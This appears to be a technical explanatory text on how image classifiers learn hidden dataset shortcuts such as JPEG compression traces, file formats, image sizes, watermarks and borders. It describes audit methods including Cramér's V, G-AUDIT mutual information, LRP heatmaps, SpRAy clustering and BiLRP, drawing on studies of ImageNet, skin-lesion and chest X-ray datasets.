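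A compression trace can work as a shortcut only if it correlates with the labels. Stojnić and colleagues measured this correlation with Cramér's V, which extends phi to tables with many rows and columns. The rows are ImageNet's categories and the columns are combinations of quality level and subsampling. A cell's expected count is the number of images it would hold if categories and settings were unrelated. Each cell contributes the squared difference between its actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count, and chi-squared is the sum of these contributions. V is √(chi-squared / (n(k − 1))), where n is the number of images and k is the smaller of the number of rows and the number of columns. It runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for the strongest possible one, and for a two-by-two table it equals the absolute value of phi.

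V was 0.047 for the 1,000-category ImageNet and 0.067 for the larger version, which has about 21,000 categories and 14 million images. Both values are low, and Stojnić and colleagues say they are hard to interpret except by comparison with each other. The real relation may be even weaker than these values suggest, because with so many categories the counts never match the expected values exactly, and V is above zero even when there is no relation. By a rough calculation with the plain formula, chance alone would give about 0.028 for the smaller dataset and 0.039 for the larger. Correcting for this leaves about 0.04 and 0.05, so the larger dataset still has the higher value.

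Models trained on the larger dataset were also more sensitive to compression. A simple classifier could recover the JPEG settings from their features more accurately, and the settings interfered more with object recognition. Stojnić and colleagues labelled each test picture according to the training pictures with the most similar features. First they recompressed the pictures so that each test picture had the same settings as training pictures in its own category and different settings from the rest. Then they did the reverse. A model unaffected by compression would score the same both times, so the gap between the two scores measures the interference.

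The two versions of ImageNet differ in many ways besides their compression, so this comparison can't show that the correlation caused the sensitivity. The researchers therefore created correlations of known strength. They defined 22 compression settings, from 11 quality levels and two kinds of subsampling, and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 categories. They then recompressed every training image, using its category's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. Cramér's V roughly equals that probability, so 80% gives a V of about 0.8. They trained a separate network on each version of the dataset.

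As the correlation between JPEG settings and image category grew stronger, the settings could be recovered more accurately from the network's features and interfered more with recognition. At strong correlations, accuracy fell on the ordinary test images. But when the team recompressed the test images in the same way as the training images, accuracy rose as the correlation grew. The network was relying on an artifact, as it did with the horse watermark, but nobody can see this one. At full correlation, the features of two sample categories were almost completely mixed together, and the images were separated by their compression instead.

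This is good evidence that a network will learn an invisible cue that predicts the label. It is weaker evidence about the original ImageNet, because most of the planted correlations were far stronger than the natural one. The best evidence about the natural correlation comes from the version that removed it by giving every image a random compression setting. The settings were harder to recover from a network trained on that version than from one trained on the original images, which suggests that the original correlations have some effect. But training on randomly recompressed images might also teach a network to ignore compression, which would produce the same result.

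The effect also extended beyond JPEG compression. As the planted correlation grew, the features became more predictive of how an image had been resized, the make of the camera and the aperture (the width of the lens opening), although the team had linked none of these to the labels. The networks seem to have learned to preserve faint pixel-level detail in general. Stojnić and colleagues followed the compression traces through the five blocks of layers in their networks. Every network picked up the traces within the first two blocks. The one trained on ordinary ImageNet gradually lost them in its later blocks, while the one trained on strongly correlated images kept them to the end.

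The researchers studied camera settings in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web. About 40 million of the pictures still have Exif tags, the details that a camera writes into a file. The researchers grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and compared camera settings across them. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. Exposure times differed between pictures of birds and kitchens. These links come from how people photograph things, so they might hold in other collections too.

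They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample, with a V of 0.255 between topics and camera settings. The second concentrated each combination of settings on a few topics, which raised V to 0.396, and the third evened out the topics, which lowered it to 0.166. The type of camera interfered most with networks trained on the most correlated subset, and tended to interfere least with those trained on the least correlated. But the results on how well the features revealed the settings were less conclusive, and the selection changed the mix of topics as well as the correlation. The JPEG experiment is stronger evidence because it kept the pictures the same and changed only their compression.

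Saving every picture in the same way doesn't necessarily remove the traces. Stojnić and colleagues also trained networks on pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved at the same high JPEG quality. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as those trained on real ImageNet photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had learned to imitate the traces in its training data, together with the objects they accompanied.

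### What more time and better tools would change

Extra time helps attention less than one might hope. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven ways of getting people to find more rare targets. Making people answer more slowly didn't work, and neither did having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right worked, but this also led people to report more targets that weren't there. A more recent paper, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that scattering known targets through the task and telling people afterwards whether they had found them also reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target planted. A dataset owner could use the same method to keep reviewers alert to watermarks, but it would probably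 do little to help them find an artifact the owner hadn't thought of.

Better viewing tools are more promising. A button for going back to the previous picture would take almost no work to add, and Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest that reviewers would use it well. A screen that showed the bottom left corner of 50 horse pictures side by side would make VOC's watermark very hard to overlook, because reviewers would see about ten tags and no horses. Somebody would still have to choose which corner to show, or a program could show every region in turn, which would mean many more screens to check.

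Software can do nearly all of the comparison, since it is mostly counting. Once a reviewer has named a cue and marked the pictures that have it, a program can instantly produce the four counts for every class. Giving reviewers more time is a poor substitute, as Liu and He's participants had as much as they wanted and still averaged 45.4%. The reviewer still has to think of the cue, and a grid with horses on one side and a random mixture of other classes on the other would at least show both groups being compared.

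If human eyes can't detect a compression trace, more time or a bigger screen won't help. A heatmap may not help much either. It revealed the watermark because the watermark was in one place, but compression affects the whole picture, so there is no particular spot to inspect. Developers can make a network rely less on such traces without seeing them, by randomly changing the colours of the training pictures, blurring them and turning some grey. Stojnić and colleagues found that this combination reduced sensitivity to both compression and camera settings by a large factor.

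To find the traces in a dataset, an auditor has to work from records instead of pictures. A program can read the JPEG settings from each file and tabulate them against the labels without anyone opening an image. Camera settings are harder to obtain. Only about 2% of the pictures in Re-LAION-2B still have their Exif tags, and the rest have no camera settings to tabulate, even if the camera's trace is still in the pixels.

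## Testing recorded attributes against the labels

Tabulating JPEG settings against labels is one case of a more general audit, which counts how often each metadata value occurs with each label. Metadata here means the recorded facts about an image other than its label, such as the file format, size, camera, clinic or year. The audit doesn't require a trained classifier.

Datasets for detecting AI-generated images are a good place to start. Every image is labelled real or generated, and the two kinds usually reach the dataset through different software. As a result, the counts of a recorded attribute often differ so much between the two labels that no statistical test is needed to see the difference.

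### File formats in datasets of generated images

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared the real and generated pictures in six such datasets. In five of them, the real pictures were JPEGs and the generated ones were PNGs, a format that keeps every pixel unchanged. The sizes differed too. GenImage, one of the biggest of the six, takes its real photographs from ImageNet, where sizes vary widely. Its generated pictures come from eight generators, each of which produces a single size (128, 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels square).

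A cross-table of GenImage's file formats and labels has two empty cells out of four, because all the real pictures are JPEGs and none of the generated ones are. A program could therefore label every picture correctly from its file extension alone. Detectors receive only the pixels, but JPEG compression leaves traces there too. To test whether detectors use these traces, Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard neural network, on the pictures from each generator. When they JPEG-compressed the generated test pictures, the detectors classified many of them as real.

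Compression might have removed the generators' traces, so the team also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which had no such traces. The detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney classified 80.45% of these photographs as real when they were PNGs, 94.84% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. It had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph.

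The team then trained new detectors on real and generated pictures with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. They did this for three generators and tested each detector on pictures from all eight. Average accuracy rose from 71.68% to 82.74%, although the new training sets had less than a quarter as many pictures. The two tests weren't quite identical, because the team re-saved the generated test pictures as JPEGs for the new detectors. When detectors trained on Stable Diffusion were tested on pictures from Wukong, which has the same output size, the new ones were about seven points less accurate than the old ones. This suggests that size had been helping the old detectors there.

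Real and generated images can match in format and size and still differ in another recorded attribute. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a detection system on 2,000 pictures of faces, half real and half generated, all JPEGs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A JPEG file also contains a quantisation table, a grid of numbers that sets how coarsely the software rounds off fine detail. The team checked the first 250 pictures of each kind and found one table in every real picture and a different one in every generated picture. They had already run their main experiments by then, and checked only because a reviewer asked.

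The best single detector from Singh and colleagues had an AUC of 0.996 on these faces. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random picture of one kind above a random picture of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The team can't tell how much of the 0.996 came from compression.

*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) found that in Chameleon, a collection of real and generated pictures from the web, all 14,863 real pictures are exactly 500 pixels wide, compared with one of the 11,170 generated ones. A program that measured only width could therefore sort the pictures almost perfectly.

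Removing such an artifact is harder than finding it. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a dataset in which the real pictures were WebP files, another compressed format, and the generated ones were JPEGs. The researchers converted the generated pictures to WebP, but the grid that JPEG compression leaves in the pixels survived, so the shortcut weakened without disappearing. Saving everything as JPEG would have been no better, because the generated pictures would have been JPEG-compressed twice on the same grid and the real ones only once.

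Image sizes cause similar trouble. The real photographs in Pandey's dataset are much larger than the generated pictures, so Pandey matched their sizes by either shrinking or cropping the photographs. Pandey's detector beat a rival by 4.4 percentage points after shrinking but trailed it by 9.7 points after cropping.

An artifact in the files can also distort a test even when the detector has learned nothing from it. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examined detectors that are not trained on real and generated examples. Saving 1,500 GenImage pictures as JPEGs at the same quality changed the overall AUCs by at most 0.01. But one detector had seemed to improve by 0.022 under heavy compression, and that odd gain halved once all the files had the same format.

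The direction in which a trained detector's scores move when pictures are compressed can show whether it relies on compression. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, reason that the scores of real and generated pictures should move in opposite directions, towards the middle, if compression only hides the evidence, but in the same direction if the detector uses compression as a cue. They trained a detector on compressed real pictures and uncompressed generated ones, then compressed test pictures of both kinds. On a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (generated), the average score fell by 0.49 for real pictures and 0.57 for generated ones.

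Retraining is a less direct check. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) presents a detector trained on JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. When later trained on PNGs alone, it still did well on both formats, and the paper presents this as proof that it doesn't rely on the format difference. The result proves that the method can work without that difference, but the original detector could still have been using it.

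### How many bits an attribute gives away

Most metadata is less strongly linked to the label than these file formats are, and a column such as "year" has many values. To rank such columns, an auditor needs one number for each. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) proposes G-AUDIT, a method that uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The paper calls an attribute's mutual information with the label its utility.

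The calculation starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a label Y whose values have probabilities p, the entropy is H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when the answer is certain. H(Y|A) is the average entropy that remains once the attribute A is known, and the mutual information is the difference:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

For example, suppose, as before, that 112 of the 561 horse pictures in VOC have the watermark and none of the other 9,402 pictures do.

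- Horses make up 5.63% of the 9,963 pictures, so the label "horse or not" has an entropy of 0.3126 bits.
- Among the 112 tagged pictures, every one is a horse, so no uncertainty remains.
- Among the 9,851 untagged pictures, 449 are horses, or 4.56%, which leaves 0.2673 bits.
- Averaged over all the pictures, the remaining entropy is (9,851 / 9,963) × 0.2673 = 0.2643 bits.

The tag's utility is therefore 0.3126 − 0.2643 = 0.048 bits, which means that knowing the tag removes about 15% of the uncertainty about the label. For comparison, knowing the width of a Chameleon picture removes more than 99.9% of the uncertainty about whether the picture is real.

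Like phi, mutual information can be modest for a perfectly reliable cue, because it is an average over the whole dataset and 99% of the pictures have no tag. If another column recorded whether each picture was taken outdoors, and this was true of 90% of the horse pictures and 40% of the rest, its utility would be 0.042 bits, nearly the same as the tag's, although only 12% of the outdoor pictures would show a horse. An auditor who reads only the ranking could miss this difference, which is obvious in the cross-table. It is therefore worth checking the cross-table for rows in which nearly all the pictures have the same label, even when the utility is small.

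Raw utility can be misleadingly high for attributes with many values. Every file name in a dataset is unique, so file names would predict every label perfectly and have the highest possible utility, but they would not help predict the label of a new picture. G-AUDIT therefore adjusts the raw figure for the number of categories and the entropies involved. On the adjusted scale, 0 means the attribute matches the label no better than chance, and 1 means it matches exactly.

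### Whether the pixels reveal the attribute

A classifier normally receives the picture without its metadata, so an attribute can do harm only if it can be inferred from the pixels. Drenkow and colleagues call this detectability and measure it by training a separate network to predict the attribute from the picture. They divide the dataset into several parts and predict the attribute for each part with a network trained on the others. Detectability is MI(A;Â), the mutual information between the true attribute A and the predictions Â. Measuring it doesn't involve a model of the actual task, such as diagnosing cancer.

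A network can predict an attribute from an image just because the attribute correlates with the label. If most malignant skin lesions in a dataset come from one clinic, a network can guess the clinic by recognising cancer, even if the clinic itself has no effect on the images. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of G-AUDIT, demonstrated this by inventing an attribute that tended to go with the malignant label and leaving the images unchanged. Networks trained to predict the attribute did well above chance, because they could use the signs of malignancy. The mutual information measured among images with the same label was indistinguishable from zero.

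G-AUDIT deals with this by training a separate network for each label, one on malignant pictures and one on benign ones. This is called conditioning on the label, and it makes sense when the label affects how the picture looks, as when a disease changes the skin's appearance.

When the influence runs the other way, conditioning can create a spurious link. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of patients who may die of either wounds or disease. Even if the two are unrelated in the whole population, patients who died without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, because something else must have killed them. A network trained only on patients who died could therefore predict wounds from signs of disease, making wounds look detectable when they aren't. Statisticians call death a collider in this example because both wounds and disease can cause it. For such data, G-AUDIT uses one network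 for all labels. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which case applies. For a set of medical notes where the direction was unclear, the researchers tried both approaches and found fairly small differences.

Conditioning also fails in the most dangerous case, when the attribute and the label match completely. GenImage's generated pictures are all PNGs, so a network trained on them alone will predict "PNG" every time. Whatever the pixels contain, Data AUDIT's formula would give format a detectability of zero, because it counts only the information within each label. According to its published description, G-AUDIT pools the predictions for all labels before scoring, and the pooled predictions would match the formats perfectly, also regardless of the pixels.

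Weaker links would cause a milder form of the same problem. Pavlak and colleagues report that measured detectability fell as utility rose, but pooling could raise it instead. The solution is to get pictures that break the link, as Grommelt and colleagues did when they tested the same real photographs in both formats.

### Skin lesions

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the training images of ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions. They grouped the diagnoses as malignant or benign and left out any image with a missing attribute.

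| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size rank above every patient attribute on both measures. The networks could recover the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. Year, height and width have nothing to do with cancer, and the researchers think they are proxies for the camera or the clinic. This fits the camera traces Stojnić and colleagues found in vision encoders. The three may even be a single artifact, since a clinic that joined in a particular year would tend to send pictures of one size.

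The patient attributes show why both measures are needed. The networks could detect skin colour fairly well, but it carries no information about the label in this dataset. Age carries some information about the label, but the networks could barely detect it from the images.

The link between a patient's age and the diagnosis may be sound, since a doctor has good reason to consider age when assessing a mole. The formulas can't distinguish sound links from faults. For example, a column for manes added to the VOC data would score high on both measures, even though manes are a legitimate cue for recognizing horses. Drenkow and colleagues therefore describe their results as hypotheses for domain experts to judge.

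Pavlak and colleagues made that judgement beforehand in their 2023 study. They examined HAM10000, an older skin-lesion collection from two sites, using 7,387 images after removing repeated pictures of the same lesion. They set aside age, sex and place on the body as clinically relevant and ranked the rest by concern. The source of the data came first, followed by skin colour, rulers in the picture, and violet surgical ink marks. Earlier researchers had found that networks used rulers as a cue for melanoma, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. The source was easier to detect and more informative than the rulers, and the team believed they were the first to document it.

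A utility of 0.05 doesn't tell a developer how much damage to expect, so Drenkow and colleagues add a calibration step:

1. They plant an attribute that any network can see, such as a watermark in a fixed position, so that it matches the label exactly.
2. They flip it on randomly chosen pictures until its utility falls to the level they want to study.
3. They train a classifier for the real task on these pictures.
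4. They test the classifier on pictures where the mark goes with the label as it did in training, then on pictures where every benign lesion has the mark and no malignant one does.

The difference between the two AUCs is the estimated worst case. At the utilities of year and image size, it was about 0.2.

That is a large loss from a weak link. If two labels are equally common, a yes-or-no attribute with a utility of 0.05 agrees with the label only about 63% of the time. Year and image size have more than two values, so the comparison is only a guide for them. The result is a good reason not to dismiss small utilities, but 0.2 is almost certainly too pessimistic as a forecast. It assumes that the link reverses completely in the new pictures, which is unlikely at a real hospital, and that the classifier detects the attribute perfectly.

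### What the columns leave out

G-AUDIT tests each attribute separately, so it can miss two that predict the label only in combination. Suppose two clinics each contribute images of 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions. One clinic includes a ruler in every malignant image and no benign ones, and the other does the opposite. The clinic and the ruler each have a utility of zero because neither alone helps predict the diagnosis, but together they determine it.

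The method assumes that links don't cancel out like this. Exact cancellation must be rare, but partial cancellation would also push an attribute down the ranking. Testing pairs of attributes would help, and the seven in the ISIC table make only 21 pairs.

The columns can also be accurate but omit a picture's earlier processing. In one dataset that Grommelt and colleagues reviewed, most of the real photographs had been JPEGs before someone resized them and saved them as PNGs. The generated pictures were PNGs of the same size. A cross-table of format or size would show no difference between the classes, but the pixels of the real photographs could still contain traces of JPEG compression.

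Missing values also weaken these tests. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) reports that a third of the images in more than 200 public medical datasets had no information about the patient's age. If auditors drop the incomplete images, as the ISIC audit did, they can't tell whether missing values are associated with the label, as they might be if one clinic never recorded age. Drenkow and colleagues kept missing values as attributes when they audited the records of intensive-care patients, and many of the most detectable potential shortcuts were missing values.

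An attribute that nobody recorded can't be tested. Rulers appear in the 2023 ranking because the team had extra metadata from another research group. The ISIC 2019 table has no row for rulers, but the pictures may still contain them.

Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have automatically detected watermarks on X-rays and drains in patients' chests, two cues that earlier researchers found by inspecting images. It could do this only if the dataset had a column for watermarks or drains, or for something closely linked to them, such as the hospital. The calculation for the VOC horses has the same limitation, because it used a count of tagged pictures from people who had already found the tag. Without that count, the most promising column to test would have been one naming the person who uploaded each photograph. If the tagged pictures came from a few accounts, the test could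 have flagged those accounts because almost all their photographs were of horses.

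## Clustering heatmaps to find how a model decides

According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the tagged horse pictures came from a single horse-themed image repository. If the metadata doesn't record the source, an auditor can instead check which parts of the pictures raise a trained model's scores. A heatmap shows this for one picture, but a class can have hundreds of pictures. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), introduced in the same paper, groups similar heatmaps within a class so that a person has to examine only a few from each group.

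### Dividing a score among the pixels

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that revealed the watermark. A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer below by learned weights and adds up the results. In the usual design, it passes the total on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. LRP goes back through the layers from the final score and divides it up without gain or loss, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score:

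Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

Here f(x) is the model's score for picture x, and Rₚ is the share, or relevance, of pixel p. To keep the total constant, LRP divides each unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j (the value of i times the weight between them), then unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, a picture might have just two pixels, a corner pixel with the value 1 and a horse pixel with the value 2, and a network might have two units between the pixels and the score.

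| | From the corner | From the horse | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 4 |
| Unit B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 2 |

Suppose the score for "horse" is twice A plus B, which makes 10. Working backwards, A contributed 8 of the 10 and B contributed 2. Three quarters of A's value came from the corner, so the corner gets 6 of A's 8 and the horse gets 2. B's value came equally from both pixels, so each gets 1. The corner ends up with 7 and the horse with 3, which add up to the original 10. A heatmap of this picture would be brightest in the corner.

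A heatmap can be wrong even if its values add up to the model's score, because the same score can be divided in many ways. LRP has several rules for dividing relevance, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different ones for their two models. The Fisher vector classifier describes patches of the image instead of single pixels, so they spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which made its heatmaps blurrier. They also added a small constant to some denominators to avoid dividing by nearly zero, which makes the total only approximate. Some of the difference between the two models' heatmaps therefore comes from the rules. This is a good reason to confirm a suspicious heatmap by editing the image, as the researchers did with the watermark.

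### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy takes one class at a time. For the VOC horses, it goes as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for each of the 274 horse pictures in the test set.
2. Shrink every heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues set the number of neighbours to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, which is about six here.
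4. Record the links in a table W, with a row and a column for every heatmap, a 1 where two heatmaps have a link and a 0 where they don't. Make a second table D that has each heatmap's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtract to get the graph Laplacian, L = D − W.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of L, sort them from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.
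6. Assign each heatmap to a cluster with a standard clustering program, and have a person look at the heatmaps and pictures in each.

The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which Lv = λv has a solution v other than zero, where v is a list with one value for each heatmap. They count clusters because of the identity

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. The sum is zero only if linked heatmaps always have equal values. When a chain of links connects every heatmap to every other, they must all have the same value, and L has a single eigenvalue of zero. When the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them, each group can have a value of its own, and L has two.

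Suppose that, of five heatmaps, three are all linked to one another and the other two are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with a jump after the two zeros. Real groups are seldom this separate. If a single link joins the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one zero remains, but the biggest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two clusters.

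The jump becomes less distinct as groups overlap more. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with artificial data drawn from four bell curves. The four clusters were obvious when the curves were narrow and still clear when they overlapped a little, but the distinct jump disappeared when they overlapped heavily. For the real heatmaps, they used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave similar results.

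### Four ways to recognise a horse

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps jump after the third and again after the fourth. The team inspected the clusters and found four strategies. In some pictures the classifier relied on the horse and its rider, and in others on hurdles and other things found at riding events. In the remaining two clusters it relied on the watermark, with portrait pictures in one cluster and landscape pictures in the other. These two clusters are probably separate because the shrinking step squeezes both formats into the same square grid, which moves the watermark to slightly different cells.

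Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the watermarked ones. The largest jump in their eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single cluster, and neighbouring pictures resembled each other in layout and colour. If the watermark covers four of the 400 cells in a shrunken picture, the other 396, filled with grass, sky and horse, almost entirely determine which pictures count as neighbours. But most of the heat in the classifier's heatmap of a watermarked picture can be in those four cells, in which case two watermarked photographs with nothing else in common have nearly identical heatmaps. Like the photographs, the heatmaps of the neural network, which did not use the watermark, formed a single cluster.

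The team already knew about the watermark from the 2015 paper, so this result is less impressive than a new discovery. It does show that the clusters correspond to real differences in how the classifier works. The classifier found considerably more of the horse pictures with the watermark than of those without it, whereas the network did about equally well on both.

The same comparison misleadingly suggested that hurdles helped both models. Photographs with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network's heatmaps on these pictures highlighted the horse and the rider's knees but not the hurdle. Only the Fisher vector classifier was using the hurdle. A heatmap can sometimes show which of two features a model uses when they usually appear together and a comparison of scores can't separate them.

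### The border around the aeroplanes

The team ranked the 20 classes by their second eigenvalue. A low value means that some heatmaps nearly form a separate group. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses ranked first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before the next class. The boat clusters reflected the classifier's reliance on water.

The "aeroplane" class stood out for the network. Its eigenvalues had several unusually large jumps, and one small cluster contained heatmaps with strips of heat along the top and bottom edges. All the pictures in that cluster showed aeroplanes against clear blue sky.

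The strips came from how the team had prepared the photographs. The network accepts only square inputs, so they had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the empty space by repeating the edge pixels. They then cropped the result to the central 227 by 227 pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph gets 32 rows of padding above and below, and about 17 rows remain on each side after cropping. If the photograph shows a plane in the air, the padding is usually a smooth band of blue, and the network had learned to treat such bands as evidence of an aeroplane.

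To test this, the researchers made the pictures square by mirroring the edges, cropping, or filling the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise instead. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score on aeroplane photographs. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. On about 4,700 photographs without aeroplanes, a smooth border of a suitable colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. Their explanation is that a camera pointing up at a plane tends to leave out rooftops and other things near the ground.

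The experiment is convincing because it changes the border and leaves most of the picture alone. Most of the network's evidence came from the planes themselves, so the result doesn't mean that it recognised aeroplanes mainly by the image borders, and Lapuschkin and colleagues don't think it did.

This is the strongest result for SpRAy, because the same group had already inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the border. Reviewing the VOC files couldn't have revealed the border either, because the filling isn't in them. The network had seemed to be the sound model in the horse comparison, but it also used a shortcut.

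The Fisher vector classifier also responded to plain, empty background in aeroplane pictures, mostly in the top left of the image. The team could see this when they plotted the heatmaps as points in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, but it was much less apparent in the eigenvalues. An auditor who checked only the classes with the largest jumps in eigenvalues could have missed it.

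### A thousand classes

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is manageable for 20 classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) therefore added a score that ranks classes automatically. For each class, a program clusters the heatmaps in several ways, for instance with different numbers of clusters. It then uses Fisher discriminant analysis to measure how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread within them. The class's score, τ, is the average of these measurements.

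In a simplified one-dimensional example, a class has two clusters of heatmaps, one at positions 0, 1 and 2 and the other at 10, 11 and 12. The cluster averages are 1 and 11, each 5 away from the overall average of 6, so the scatter between clusters is 5² + 5² = 50. The scatter within the clusters is 4, so the ratio is 12.5. If the second cluster were at 3, 4 and 5 instead, the ratio would be about 1.1. A person would inspect the classes with the highest ratios first.

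A high τ is a reason to inspect a class, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on an artifact. A class can also split cleanly because its objects come in two kinds, such as boats with and without sails. A low τ doesn't rule out an artifact either, because if the model used the same one in every picture of the class, all the heatmaps would fall into a single cluster.

Anders and colleagues applied their methods to ImageNet, the skin lesion images of ISIC 2019 and the face photographs of Adience, and reported biases and artifacts in all three. They contrast accidental artifacts with backdoors, which are marks that an attacker adds to training pictures along with false labels. A picture with a backdoor shows something that doesn't belong in its class, so an outlier detector can find it. Accidental artifacts are harder to detect because a picture that contains one, such as a tagged picture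 of a horse, still fits its class.

Their paper also uses the clusters to repair the model. Once a person has identified an artifact, they can sort the pictures into those with it and those without. One repair adds the artifact to pictures of other classes and continues training, so that it no longer predicts the label. The other requires little or no retraining. It finds the direction v in the network's internal values that best separates pictures with the artifact from those without, and replaces the internal values x with

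h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is, v has length 1 and z is the average for pictures without the artifact. Every picture then has the same value along v, while everything at right angles to v stays the same. As Anders and colleagues acknowledge, this relies on the strong assumption that the network stores nothing else along v. If the direction for "watermark" partly overlapped with the one for "grass", the repair would remove some of the grass too.

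### Models trained without labels

Many developers now train a small classifier on the features of a vision encoder that someone else trained without class labels. A shortcut in those features can pass into every classifier built on them. SpRAy can't examine the features directly, because it starts from a class score, which the encoder doesn't produce.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, explain the similarity between two pictures instead. They measure similarity by multiplying the two pictures' values for each feature and adding up the products. A version of LRP called BiLRP then divides this total among pairs of regions, one from each picture. For example, a feature with the value 4 in both pictures adds 16 to their similarity. If a caption contributes 3 of the 4 in each picture, the pair of captions gets 3 × 3 = 9 of the 16. The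 researchers examined the explanations for example pairs without clustering them.

One model they examined was PubMedCLIP, which had learned from medical images and their captions. They used its features to train a detector for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive cases all came from a collection on GitHub, while the negatives came from both that collection and a much larger archive at the US National Institutes of Health. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every X-ray from the archive correctly but labeled ten of the 25 negatives from GitHub (40%) as positive.

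In two example pairs of positive X-rays, the similarity came from writing on the images. This could explain the errors, since the writing would make it harder to tell GitHub's positives from its negatives. But two pairs are too few to tell how many of the ten mistakes it caused. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that their method found the problem without any record of where each X-ray came from.

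Kauffmann and colleagues have better evidence for ImageNet's trucks. CLIP, a general model trained to match internet pictures with their captions, rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar largely because of a logo in the lower left corner. Anders and colleagues had already pointed out reliance on such logos in models trained with labels. When Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%. The change did not reduce accuracy on the original pictures, which was 85.2% afterward.

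Their test on fish followed up on work by Luccioni and Rolnick, who had found people in most ImageNet pictures of five kinds of fish but left open whether models respond to the people. CLIP and two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, all responded to the people and not to the fish. The researchers then tested fish classifiers only on pictures with people in them, balanced so that a person was no longer a clue to the species.

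| Features from | Accuracy on all fish pictures | Accuracy on pictures with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| A network trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The network trained with labels also lost two points, so the pictures with people may be harder, but that doesn't easily explain why Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come more from the training methods than from the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is often enough for that. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps it do so. This explanation is plausible, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins did recognise the garbage trucks by the trucks themselves. But CLIP also learned from different pictures, so the comparison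 doesn't separate the method's effect from the data's.

The part of the paper most useful for finding invisible artifacts is a study of a simple factory-inspection detector, which flags a product as faulty if its picture differs too much from pictures of good ones. The detector's heatmaps highlighted the faults but also showed some heat scattered over the background. To find out why, the researchers inserted a step that converts the picture into frequencies (coarse shapes and fine grain) and back. This doesn't change the detector's output, but it lets LRP divide the score among frequencies as well as pixels. Much of the background heat came from the finest grain.

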